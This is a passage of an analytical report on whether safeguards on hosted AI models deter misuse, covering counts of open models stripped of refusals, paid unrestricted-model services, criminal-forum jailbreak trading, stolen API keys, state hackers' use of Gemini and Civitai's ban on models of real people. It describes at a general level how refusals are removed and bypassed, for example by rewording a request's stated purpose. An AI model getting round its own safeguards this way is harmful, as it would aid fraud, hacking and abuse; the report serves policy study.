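For fraud, harassment and much ordinary crime, the gap between open and hosted models stopped mattering when open models became good enough. RedMonk argues that models become useful once they pass a threshold, which it places at the level of the closed models of November 2025, and that open models reached it between April and July 2026. It was writing about business software, which probably demands more of a model than a fraudulent letter does. Saxe similarly argues that no single difficult task holds back organised cybercrime. GLM-5.2 could already help with many moderately difficult tasks. Safeguards that keep such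 people from using a better hosted model therefore do little to hinder them.

Biological weapons also involve a threshold, but open models may not all have reached it, and the potential harm is so large that a delay of months is worthwhile. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. The tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3, which was below that level. Open models have improved a great deal since, but GLM-5.2's overall ability does not establish how much it would help a novice. CAISI's biology questions for it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. If an open model does cross the threshold, a closed vendor that refuses to tune a similar model will be withholding something an attacker can already download.

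## Ready-made stripped models and unrestricted services

If a host rejects an attacker's tuning job, the attacker may not need to tune anything, because other people have already posted thousands of stripped models and a few companies run such models for paying customers.

### Counting the models

Most of the stripped models that researchers have counted are on Hugging Face. In May 2026, WXXI News carried an NPR report that over 6,000 models there had had their refusals removed by abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR doesn't say who counted them. Later in the year, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000 models listed under the search word "abliterated". Anyone can repeat a search like that, but it depends on the labels that publishers choose and counts every repackaged copy separately.

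10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts original models and copies separately. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and used a language model to sort the 17,727 results. The language model identified 3,471 original models modified to stop refusing requests and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, about 2.4 per original. If that ratio also holds for CBS's 8,000 entries, they represent roughly 2,400 distinct models. The researchers did not check the sorting against human judgement, so all these figures are approximate.

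A keyword search misses the many models that publishers describe badly or not at all. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead mapped which models and training datasets derived from which others, and trained a program to infer from these links whether a model had safeguards. They tested 84 of the models that the program marked as uncensored and confirmed all of them. About three quarters of the uncensored models they counted are compressed copies, and some of the rest never had refusals to remove.

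Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for models using 18 keywords and kept only text generators. One keyword was "roleplay", which also appears on models made for harmless games. The security company ThreatDown, in *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides of the same*, counted models whose publishers labelled them as free of guardrails.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Total |
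|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including copies and models that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models matching 18 keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Stripped originals, and compressed copies | 3,471 and 8,164 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models stripped by one technique | over 6,000 |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Models that publishers labelled guardrail-free | over 6,000 |
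| CBS News | later in 2026 | Models under one search word | over 8,000 |

The totals don't show a trend, because each row covers something different. The counts of new models are better evidence of growth. ThreatDown found 75 new guardrail-free models in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. 10a Labs ties much of the rise to the automatic program that the Financial Times later used on Llama 3.3. People published about 89 stripped originals a month in the 22 months before the program's release in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Roughly half of the later models were made with the program.

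The program's creator told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. By 10a Labs' figures, people had made only about 800 original models with it by early March. The creator's count of models is plausible if it includes repackaged copies or if output jumped in the spring, but no independent source has confirmed it.

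### What a download count leaves out

ThreatDown reports 22 million downloads in 30 days across the 6,000 stripped models it counted. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use these models, and the total is less striking given that OpenAI's unmodified gpt-oss-120b alone gets more than 3 million a month.

Sokhansanj explains that download counts can overstate the number of users because Hugging Face publishes downloads per entry, not per user, and somebody who runs a model on a new cloud machine downloads it again each time. A single developer with an automated set-up can therefore add hundreds. Counts can also understate the number of users. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds one to the count, and copies shared through other sites add nothing. Some entries have hidden download counts.

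The models that Lin and colleagues identified averaged 15,461 downloads each, but fewer than 8% had more than 10,000, and ten models account for nearly half of the total. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, is a general-purpose model that its developer released without any moderation. Two others in the top ten were uploaded in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. People download these three for all sorts of ordinary work, and none of them had safeguards removed. The study's largest download figures therefore mostly reflect something other than demand for stripped models.

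Popularity is also easy to fake. In May 2026 a repository that imitated an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. It had more than 240,000 downloads before the site removed it, and most of its "likes" came from automated accounts. It installed malware that stole data from Windows computers. The repository did not involve a stripped model, but an attacker who downloads one from a stranger runs the same risk.

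The counts show that the supply of stripped models is large and growing, but they don't measure how many people use them or for what purpose.

### One person's work serves everyone after him

The defenders' argument about skill assumes that attackers have to do the work themselves, but one competent person can strip a model and publish it for others to use. According to 10a Labs, at least 1,055 people or groups had published an original stripped model by March 2026. Of these, 61% had published exactly one, while 22 had made 31% of all the originals.

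A largely separate set of people then makes the models easy to run. They compress the weights so that a model fits on a home computer, and convert the files for the programs that most people use. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of them takes public requests, with around 3,000 discussions so far, so users who can't convert a model can ask for it. Others made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 original models.

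An unskilled person therefore needs to find a model, pick a version that fits their machine and install a program to run it. This takes some effort, but much less than stripping a model, even though stripping a small one now takes only minutes. In the decision model, the skill part of c drops from the effort of learning a technique to the effort of following installation instructions.

Even that remaining effort seems to have limited use. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models. People were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the automatic stripping program came out, and this coincided with the spread of a service that installs such models with one command. 10a Labs concludes that use follows ease of installation more than the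 number of models available.

If that is right, it partly supports the defenders' case, because it means small inconveniences had been putting people off. It also means those inconveniences are disappearing. The evidence is only a coincidence in timing, and it concerns programmers rather than the casual users the defenders have in mind. But 110 of the projects connect a model to the messaging service Telegram, where users only have to type a message.

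It is unclear how many of these applications are meant for harm. 10a Labs' language model classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, a category that included hacking, fraud and malware. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review a smaller set of 229. They put only 14 in their malicious categories, all for sexual role-play or storytelling, and considered most of the others benign. The later set may contain a larger share of malicious applications, but two people reading for seven days probably made fewer mistakes than one automatic pass.

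### Where a ready-made model falls short

The free models are mostly small. Of the entries 10a Labs examined, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a laptop or a gaming computer. Models of this size can write abusive messages and probably most fraudulent letters, but they are far smaller than the models measured in the previous section's hacking tests. Stripped copies of GLM-5.3 also circulate, but anyone who downloads one still has to rent a machine big enough to run it.

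Free models also serve only the purposes that somebody has thought of and published for. Lin and colleagues sorted their models by what publishers advertised:

| Advertised purpose | Models |
|---|---|
| Uncensored content in general | 5,056 |
| Sexual role-play | 3,446 |
| Unrestricted programming | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 |

Sexual material dominates, and none of the study's ten categories is fraud. A general uncensored model can still write a scam letter. But nobody has published a model that imitates a particular company director or has learned a target firm's internal procedures, so an attacker who wants one still has to tune a model. Lin and colleagues also identified 398 public datasets with harmful content, which may provide training examples for common kinds of harm but not for targeting a particular victim.

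A host's safeguards most hinder attackers who need to tune a model on private material, but there may be few of them. Most of the misuse that worries people about chatbots, from threats to bomb recipes, requires only a model that will answer.

Ready-made models sometimes refuse. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to their sampled models, which answered 69% of them without a refusal, compared with 23% for models that had kept their safeguards. The rate was 89% for requests about malware and lowest, at 40%, for adult content, which is odd given how many of the models advertise sex. Sokhansanj tested a selection of modified models and got similar overall rates, 74% against 19%. Lin and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, so the true rates may be higher. A user who meets a refusal can try another model for free.

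### Services that rent out unrestricted models

Attackers who use a commercial service don't need their own hardware. Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up named after the technique for removing refusals, launched a model built on GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company removes the part of the weights responsible for refusals and says it leaves everything else alone. Customers can send requests through a web browser or from their own programs.

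*AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) gives $20 as the lowest price. The article is a weak source because its summary credits the service with stripping models in under ten minutes, a result that the Financial Times obtained with a free program, and it doesn't report how much use $20 buys. But the price is in line with those of similar businesses. Lin and colleagues found a sexual role-play service with more than 14,000 active users and monthly fees from $19.99 to $99.99. 10a Labs describes another company that sells an unrestricted model at $0.20 per million input tokens, alongside ordinary models from the big developers.

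If the $20 price is right, running the full GLM-5.3 privately for a month costs about a thousand times as much. In the decision model, where the unguarded host costs $50, safeguards deter nobody if a $20 service offers a model at least 40% as useful as the one the host refused to tune. The service's model probably won't be that useful to an attacker who needs one trained on his own data.

Paying a company, unlike downloading a model, may reveal who the customer is. That risk looks low with Abliteration.ai, though a payment would still leave a trace. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, notes that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. In October it launched a cheaper model, based on one of DeepSeek's, and advertised that it retained neither requests nor answers, according to Wright (2026), in *Abliteration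 Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘ at the Worst Possible*.

The company sets only a few limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and customers can add their own rules. Wright cites a TechCrunch test in which the service agreed to write code that steals saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. Its agreement doesn't show that the help was accurate, and neither article says whether an expert checked it.

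The company's co-founder argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do, and some security firms told TechCrunch that they find such a model useful. Others prefer to tune existing models themselves, which is slight evidence that an off-the-shelf model doesn't always replace a tuned one, even for professionals who want a model to attack systems.

Abliteration is the most conspicuous of these businesses but not the first. In 2025, Lin and colleagues confirmed 52 web services running on models without safeguards. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code (some offered more than one thing). Eighteen sold credits, 19 sold subscriptions and the other 15 were free, so for simple purposes an attacker didn't even need to spend the $20.

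### How libraries and hosts respond

Lin and colleagues describe Hugging Face's approach as reactive. The company doesn't screen out uncensored models at upload, but intervenes when users report a model under its content policy. Of the 11,598 models in their count, 1,916 carried a notice that they were not for all audiences, which warns visitors but doesn't remove the model. Hugging Face does remove some entries, including the one that stole its downloaders' data.

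GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits content directly supporting unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value. So far, the stripping program falls into the permitted category.

Copies elsewhere would make stricter removal less effective. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues found had already spread to five other platforms. One of the three busiest repackagers, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had gathered its data. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the site removed the account or the owner closed it. It says copies of the account's models remain elsewhere but doesn't count them. The creator of the stripping program told NPR that he is working to keep the program available if sites take such models down.

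10a Labs points out that repackaging is the most concentrated part of the supply, so a library that acted against a handful of accounts would affect more models than one that pursued the thousand or so producers. Acting against those accounts would also affect a lot of innocent work, since one of the three largest mostly converts ordinary models. Others could take over, because much of the conversion is automatic. Removal can still add a little searching to each attempt, which may put off some casual users, as Bengio and colleagues expect.

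Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues that cloud companies, model libraries and the companies that serve open models all share responsibility, and that the last group in particular should vet customers who run stripped models at scale. Vetting is more practical for these companies than for those that only rent out processors, because they have the customer's model weights on their own machines and could test them with the same harmful questions that OpenAI and Microsoft put to tuned models before deployment.

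Such vetting would matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. Someone whom Tinker turned away could fine-tune GLM-5.3 on rented GPUs, but would face a second check when looking for a provider to serve it cheaply. They could avoid that check only by paying for whole machines. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on the user's own laptop, so no provider is there to vet them.

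Sellers whose product is the stripped model are a harder case. In July, Hadley warned that someone in a permissive country might offer a stripped top-tier model as a service to anyone with an account. Within two months, Abliteration was selling a stripped model from California, though the model was some months behind the best closed ones and so may not count as top-tier. Abliteration's customers are paying for the absence of restrictions, so it has little commercial reason to question them closely. Gizmodo reports that no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempt open models. Unless a law changes that, any vetting would have to come from whoever rents Abliteration its machines.

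## What identified misusers have used

Since 2023, offenders who want help from a language model have been able to use a company's service or run a model themselves. Most cases published by investigators involve a company's service, and most of those offenders typed requests into it or had their own programs send them. Some used stolen access or bought it from other criminals, and a smaller number ran or retrained open models. These choices are some evidence of how much convenience matters, but investigators find misuse far more easily on a company's servers than on a private machine.

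### Commercial models

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that hacking groups backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used Google's Gemini models in the last three months of 2025.

| Group | Country | What it used Gemini for |
|---|---|---|
| APT42 | Iran | Finding email addresses, inventing personas to approach targets, translating, fixing its own tools |
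| UNC2970 | North Korea | Profiling defence and security companies and the jobs in them |
| Temp.HEX | China | Collecting details on individuals and on separatist organisations |
| APT31 | China | Analysing weaknesses and planning tests against US targets |
| UNC795 | China | Fixing code and researching intrusions, on several days a week |
| APT41 (probably) | China | Understanding published hacking tools and translating code |

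Gemini would do much of this work for anyone, since translating a message or explaining a published program gives a model no reason to refuse. APT31 supplied a cover story for requests that might have looked suspicious. Gemini refused UNC795's requests that broke Google's rules, but the group still relied on it heavily for other work. Google closed the accounts it had linked to these groups and reported that none of them had achieved a breakthrough with AI.

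Cost and skill can't explain why groups like these used Gemini, because a state-backed hacking team can surely rent a few processors and run an open model. They more likely found Gemini better or easier to use, and refusals affected only a small part of what they wanted. Some of them may also have run open models, which Google could not have seen.

Criminals working for profit also used commercial products. In November 2025 Google found a phishing kit, a ready-made set of fake web pages for stealing passwords, that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. It was apparently built with Lovable, a commercial service that writes web applications from plain descriptions. Separately, a piece of malware sent Gemini a fixed request for a short program, which it then ran on the victim's computer. Google thinks that one person or a small group of modest skill was testing the malware. According to Google,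 the request would probably not look malicious out of context, so the attacker did not need a model with its safeguards removed.

Commercial services can also give criminals a page on a well-known company's website, which self-hosting can't. From early December 2025, criminals got ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok to write fake repair instructions for common computer problems, then published the conversations using the services' sharing feature. Anyone who followed the instructions installed malware. The trick presumably worked because victims saw the instructions on the AI company's own website.

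Anthropic has reported similar misuse of its Claude models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of spies who used a coding assistant to run common, freely available hacking tools on a larger scale, and cites a rebuttal suggesting that many of the attempts failed. According to CBS News, Anthropic later disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it had banned and reported the accounts.

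### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Programs access hosted models with an API key, a code that identifies the customer to be billed. Criminals steal these keys and sell them, and the owners pay for the stolen use. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market, supplied partly by thieves who exploit badly secured open-source programs for managing access to several AI services. Two of the targeted programs are popular in countries that block those services.

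Stolen access gets an attacker past identity checks but not past monitoring, because the attacker's requests still run on the host's servers. The same would apply to fine-tuning. New customers can no longer start fine-tuning jobs at OpenAI, but someone who took over an existing customer's account might be able to. OpenAI would then have to rely on its checks of the data and the finished model. Google reports no theft of access for fine-tuning.

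Hughes and colleagues also found forum members actively trading accounts on the main chatbot platforms and asking for help getting round bans. Many buyers wanted cheap premium accounts because they kept reaching their usage limits. They were paying for better access to commercial models when they could have downloaded, for free, a model with its safeguards removed. This suggests they valued the quality and ease of the commercial service more than freedom from its rules.

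People who buy from criminals risk being scammed, and they can hardly report it to the police. Since January 2026 the researchers have seen noticeably more scams, mostly from sellers who offer access to Claude that they don't have.

### Xanthorox and other "private" models

Some criminals sell what they describe as their own private models. Xanthorox was one of the more ambitious of these services. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports that the service's creator claimed to have built his own language models and not to depend on any outside company. He promoted it openly, with documentation on GitHub and instructional videos on YouTube, and could be contacted through Discord, Telegram or email. He advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware and phishing messages.

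Google found that Xanthorox actually ran on several third-party and commercial AI products, including Gemini, combined with free open-source programs. Google shut down the accounts and projects it had identified. The evidence that the service used Gemini is strong because Google could see that use in its own records. It is less clear whether any other part of the service ran on machines the seller controlled.

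The seller of Xanthorox had a strong reason to run a private model, since he was charging for privacy. But customers who thought they had escaped the big companies' monitoring were sending at least some of their requests through Google. Keeping a model the size of GLM-5.3 running costs more than $20,000 a month, while a commercial host charges only for use, improves its models regularly and does the maintenance.

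Xanthorox was not unusual. Rapid7, a security company, finds that most criminal AI services on sale in early 2026 relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed, thin layers over commercial services, tuned open-weight models or some combination of these. Hughes and colleagues mention a 2023 study of 212 services selling unrestricted output, which ran on eight underlying models. Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes that criminals struggle to develop custom models and rely on mature ones instead.

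Some sellers did use open models. When the makers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot withdrew it, they said that it ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and that anyone could get equal or better results by bypassing ChatGPT's refusals. They were also complaining about their press coverage, so they had a motive to play the product down. Still, it is unusual for sellers to admit that their customers could have done as well without their product.

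Advertisements are poor evidence of what such services can do. Sophos, another security company, lists AI-branded tools on English-language criminal markets in 2026 but has not tested the sellers' claims. TechRadar's *Google warns criminals are building and selling illicit AI tools* describes a maturing market that gives unskilled criminals more options. Google's investigation of Xanthorox suggests that part of that growth comes from repackaging the same commercial models.

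### What forum members say

Hughes and colleagues studied what people on criminal forums say about AI, using the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts. They found 97,895 relevant threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

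The researchers ran a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, themselves to pick out discussions of AI-assisted programming for one of their samples. About 80% of the threads it selected were relevant, but it put nearly all of them in the wrong category. The researchers found that this sample alone would have been misleading, so they also read threads drawn at random.

Forum members showed much more curiosity about unrestricted models than success in using them. They asked for free access to WormGPT and similar products, speculated about the products' effects and posted conversations in which a model had agreed to discuss something illegal. The researchers found no significant evidence that the products helped beginners learn or build working tools. Discussion of such products has declined since early 2024, and members have mostly turned to bypassing the refusals of mainstream models.

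From late 2024, forum members complained that working jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some then began sharing well-established jailbreaks for open models run offline, which keep working because nobody updates those models. But the offline models were generally much worse and slower, and they needed powerful hardware. This is the closest the forum evidence comes to showing what frustrated users do next. Critics of safeguards would expect the move to self-hosting, but members found it an unattractive substitute, which fits the defenders' view.

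Forum members' experience of open models may already be out of date. Most of the complaints come from before 2026, and the researchers stopped collecting threads about three weeks after Zhipu released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported in June that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's refusals. These discussions don't show whether they ran the model themselves or used Zhipu's own service.

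On the forums, members with some programming experience say that AI saves them time, while beginners complain that they can't spot or fix its mistakes. Most beginners already have an easier option, because other criminals sell or give away finished scripts. To appeal to them, a model with its safeguards removed would have to be better than those ready-made tools as well as commercial chatbots. Many newcomers also want company, and prefer learning from other members to asking a machine.

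Since January 2026, many forum members have started using Claude for ordinary programming, much as legitimate developers have. The researchers found little sign that this had made crime more profitable. Members announced finished projects and then complained that nobody would pay for them, and some supplemented fraud with low-paid manual work. A $500 tuning bill would be a noticeable expense for someone in that position.

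Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusals and account bans add enough cost and trouble to limit large-scale misuse, even though people can get round them, but that such measures "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers". Their evidence for the first conclusion is strongest for chatbots, where forum members describe the obstacles at length, and weaker for fine-tuning, which they discuss much less. The researchers also infer from members' silence that AI has brought no major change, since a successful new method would normally create a market for guides and tools. That is reasonable for public forums, but professional groups that work in private have no need to advertise there.

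### Offenders who run or retrain models themselves

Some offenders do take the trouble to run open models themselves. Lin and colleagues searched three criminal forums for the names of uncensored models and checked the matching posts by hand. They found skilled members teaching others to use those models locally instead of paying for criminal services. One had published a script for a self-hosted chatbot that would write malicious code, with a list of suitable models. That supports the critics' point that one competent person can serve many others, though a published guide doesn't show how many readers followed it.

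Hughes and colleagues also quote a forum member who had seen people combine a local model with photographs and a fake profile to hold sexual conversations with paying men or fraud victims. He said a difficult question soon revealed that the other party was a machine. His account is second-hand, but it shows that low-level fraudsters had at least tried running models themselves by mid-2025.

The clearest case of retraining concerns child sexual abuse. Hughes and colleagues cite research which found that abuse communities were retraining models to suit their purposes and to avoid developers' built-in restrictions, using a light form of fine-tuning that works on consumer hardware. In the decision model, these offenders face an unusually high risk on any hosted route, because a host that noticed them would probably report them to the police. They also want specialised output that a general model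 won't produce. Together, these conditions make private tuning worth the trouble, and a host's safeguards can do little about people who would avoid the host anyway.

Other offenders pay someone else to deal with the restrictions. In 2023 one forum seller charged a dollar for each fake nude image of a real woman, with discounts for larger orders. Hughes and colleagues suggest that tracking the price of such services over time could show how well safeguards work, since customers would have little reason to pay if any ordinary model made the images on request. A dollar is a low barrier for a man who wants to humiliate one person, but the cost adds up for someone targeting thousands.

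Security firms expect more self-hosting. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that attackers now have the option of downloading GLM-5.2 and building their own phishing and fraud tools instead of buying criminal models or stolen keys. In the same article, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who had reported the Russian forum discussions, said that much of the AI-written malware researchers have found isn't very good, and that attackers' skill hasn't caught up with their ambition.

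### Terrorism cases

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's record of AI incidents contained more than 30 public cases in which an AI tool had given practical help. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. They cover terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence, according to an announcement shared by the German crime-prevention organisation Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). A link to a death means that the attacker used an AI tool, whether or not he would have succeeded without it.

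The totals also don't separate commercial chatbots from models that people ran themselves. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that individuals have used chatbots for manifestos, operational advice and fantasies about attacks, while Islamic State and Boko Haram have encouraged followers to use AI for propaganda and planning. As of September 2025, GNET had found no public case in which AI provided something hard to get by other means. It also doubted whether at least two of the three cases it discussed were terrorism.

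Researchers disagree about whether terrorists will take up models stripped of their safeguards. In May 2026 three security specialists at Coventry University argued that terrorists choose tools that are cheap, reliable, easy to get and easy to adapt. For example, the Provisional IRA used a Swiss pocket timer in its bombs that was made to remind motorists about parking meters. The specialists expect AI to make propaganda and research more efficient without transforming what terrorists can do. Novel weapons would still require skill and materials, and jihadist groups may lose authority with followers if machines write their religious messages. Some of the countries worst affected by terrorism also have little internet access. In Chad, 13% of people were online in 2025.

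Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism accepted most of this reasoning in July but drew the opposite conclusion. He argues that a stripped model on private hardware is itself cheap, simple and adaptable, leaves no account or log, and has no provider that could cut the user off. He therefore sees a preference for simple tools as a reason to worry more about stripped models. He adds that prosecutions lag behind events by months or years, so today's court cases are weak evidence of what plotters are doing now.

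Hadley is right about small models, but he writes about a stripped frontier model, which needs expensive rented machines or runs very slowly at home. Even a small stripped model takes more effort than opening a chatbot on a phone, and his own tests suggest that plotters have little reason to make that effort. When his team changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research, the share of requests that ordinary models complied with rose from 17% to 42%.

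It remains unclear how much plotters fear leaving a record. The Coventry researchers mention fear of surveillance as one possible reason why terrorists have used AI so little. If that fear holds them back, a private model removes the obstacle, and Hadley's argument becomes much stronger. But private models will make no difference if terrorists simply have little use for AI, as one specialist on jihadism believes.

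### No confirmed case of misused hosted tuning

Neither Google's report nor the Cambridge study describes a confirmed case of an offender misusing a hosted fine-tuning service. The offenders whose methods Google describes mostly prompted finished models. Offenders in child abuse communities did the documented retraining themselves.

The closest case in Google's report is distillation, in which users sent Gemini large numbers of questions to train other models on its answers. One campaign used more than 100,000 requests to try to extract Gemini's detailed reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. Google attributes such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and didn't observe government-backed groups attacking its models directly. It can see the questions sent to its service, but not any training done elsewhere on the answers.

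Several explanations fit the lack of cases. Checks on uploaded data and tuned models may deter offenders, or block them so early that nobody thinks the attempt worth reporting. Most offenders may never consider tuning, because prompting already gets them what they want. Those who need a specially trained model may go straight to an open one. Some may be misusing hosted tuning undetected, particularly where the training data looks innocent. Safeguards would account for more than a little of the lack of cases only under the first explanation.

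### What hosts and investigators can see

A host can monitor activity on its own servers, so when it finds misuse it can identify the account, study the requests and publish a report, as Google and Anthropic have done. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that an attacker who runs a model locally can tune it against their targets "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". Investigators learn of local misuse only if they seize the computer, find traces in an attack or read about it on a forum.

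Suppose, for illustration, that investigators identify one in five people who misuse hosted models, but only one in a hundred who misuse models on their own machines. If each group has 500 people, the public record will contain 100 hosted cases and 5 self-hosted ones. Readers would conclude that offenders prefer hosted models by twenty to one, even though the groups are the same size. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the published cases can't show how many offenders have chosen self-hosting.

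Companies also decide which cases to publish. A threat report shows that a host is vigilant, but a host has less reason to publicise misuse of its fine-tuning service that it discovered too late. A security firm may sell protection against the threat it describes, and Hughes and colleagues warn that such firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

Forum research partly corrects for this, because members discuss hosted and private models in the same threads and have no product to protect. The Cambridge study also found that mainstream products dominate, as the companies reported, which makes it more likely that the preference is real among the low-level offenders who use public forums. The study provides little evidence about skilled groups that keep their methods to themselves, which can most easily run a model on their own.

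The lack of known tuning cases therefore doesn't prove that hosts' checks deter anyone, nor does the small number of known self-hosting cases prove that offenders gave up after a host turned them away. Hosts could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many tuning jobs they reject for harmful content and how often the same customers try again. Hosts could distinguish a careless business that corrects its data from a customer who keeps resubmitting the same harmful material, but they couldn't track anyone who left to tune an open model instead.

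## What happened when other services were blocked

No published study appears to have measured where attackers go when a fine-tuning service tightens its rules. OpenAI stopped accepting tuning jobs from new customers in May 2026, but this is a poor test because it turned away honest customers as well as attackers.

Researchers have made more progress where misuse is visible. They have counted fake sexual images people post after a website closes, and police evaluators have counted crimes near a street that officers began to patrol more heavily. The image case is the closest to fine-tuning language models because people make many of the fakes with fine-tuned models.

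### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a site where people share and train image models. Most of its files are adapters, small add-ons made by a light form of fine-tuning that steer a general image model towards a style, an object or one person's face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 221,304 adapters on the site in January 2025, of which 33,804 (15%) were labelled as imitating a real person. Civitai prohibited explicit pictures of real people on its own pages, but it could not control what people did with an adapter after downloading it.

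The number of these models had risen sharply in August 2024, when a new open image model called Flux came out. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) attributes the rise mainly to cheaper and more efficient fine-tuning. That supports the defenders' belief that cost and effort deter people, although Flux also made better pictures, which would have attracted users even if fine-tuning had not become cheaper.

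Civitai tightened its rules in steps, and in August 2024 it banned paid requests for depictions of real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 paid requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025, most of them for adapters. Of these, 323 were for depictions of a real person, and such requests continued after the ban. Rewards for all kinds of request averaged between $5 and $6, so someone with no technical skill could have a model tuned to order for a few dollars.

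In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. 404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the ban would significantly hamper the making of AI images of real people, "at least temporarily". Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and a group of users organised to save copies.

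404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and that users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The reporter matched the copies against Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on this one site, which is a minimum because the count excludes other sites and copies on private computers. The count also gives unused and popular models equal weight. If users saved the popular models first, the copies could account for much more than a tenth of the use.

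Later studies found that copies of removed models stayed available. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content and copyrighted characters. One of the eight is an archive that lists models from other sites and publishes no content policy. By the end of May 2026 it listed 8,318 such models, including 997 that Civitai had removed. The archive's back-up files on Hugging Face came from only 424 accounts.

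Wang and colleagues also found a burst of copying to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai introduced stricter content rules and about a month before it banned models of real people. They describe this as a migration and suggest that the policy may have influenced where developers published. But the archive only lists models from elsewhere, so the burst shows that somebody copied many files in a day. The developers may not have moved at all. The number of new prohibited or restricted models on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These counts are weak evidence of how the ban on models of real people affected uploads, because it took effect late in that period and covered only a small part of what the researchers counted.

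### Whether people made fewer fakes

Civitai's ban could still have worked if people made fewer fake images afterwards, even with copies of the models circulating. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of that ban alone, but two studies of the places where people request and post such images give some indication.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan between January and March 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual fakes of real people. Users had also shared links to 1,451 models described as sexual, nearly all through a single archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once and were still available. This is not the survival rate of deleted models, because people have most reason to post an archive link when the original page has gone, and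 a model that vanished completely could not appear in the count.

More than half of the fakes (56%) showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had put that share at under 5%, but one of the main sites they covered allowed only celebrities, so part of the difference comes from the choice of site. Cui and colleagues also point to newer tools that can imitate a person from one photograph, when this used to require tuning a model on about 20. An offender who wants to humiliate a classmate may therefore no longer need a tuned model, whatever Civitai allows. In July 2026 the campaign group AI Forensics reported that seven of nine image-editing tools it tried on Hugging Face made fake nudes without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

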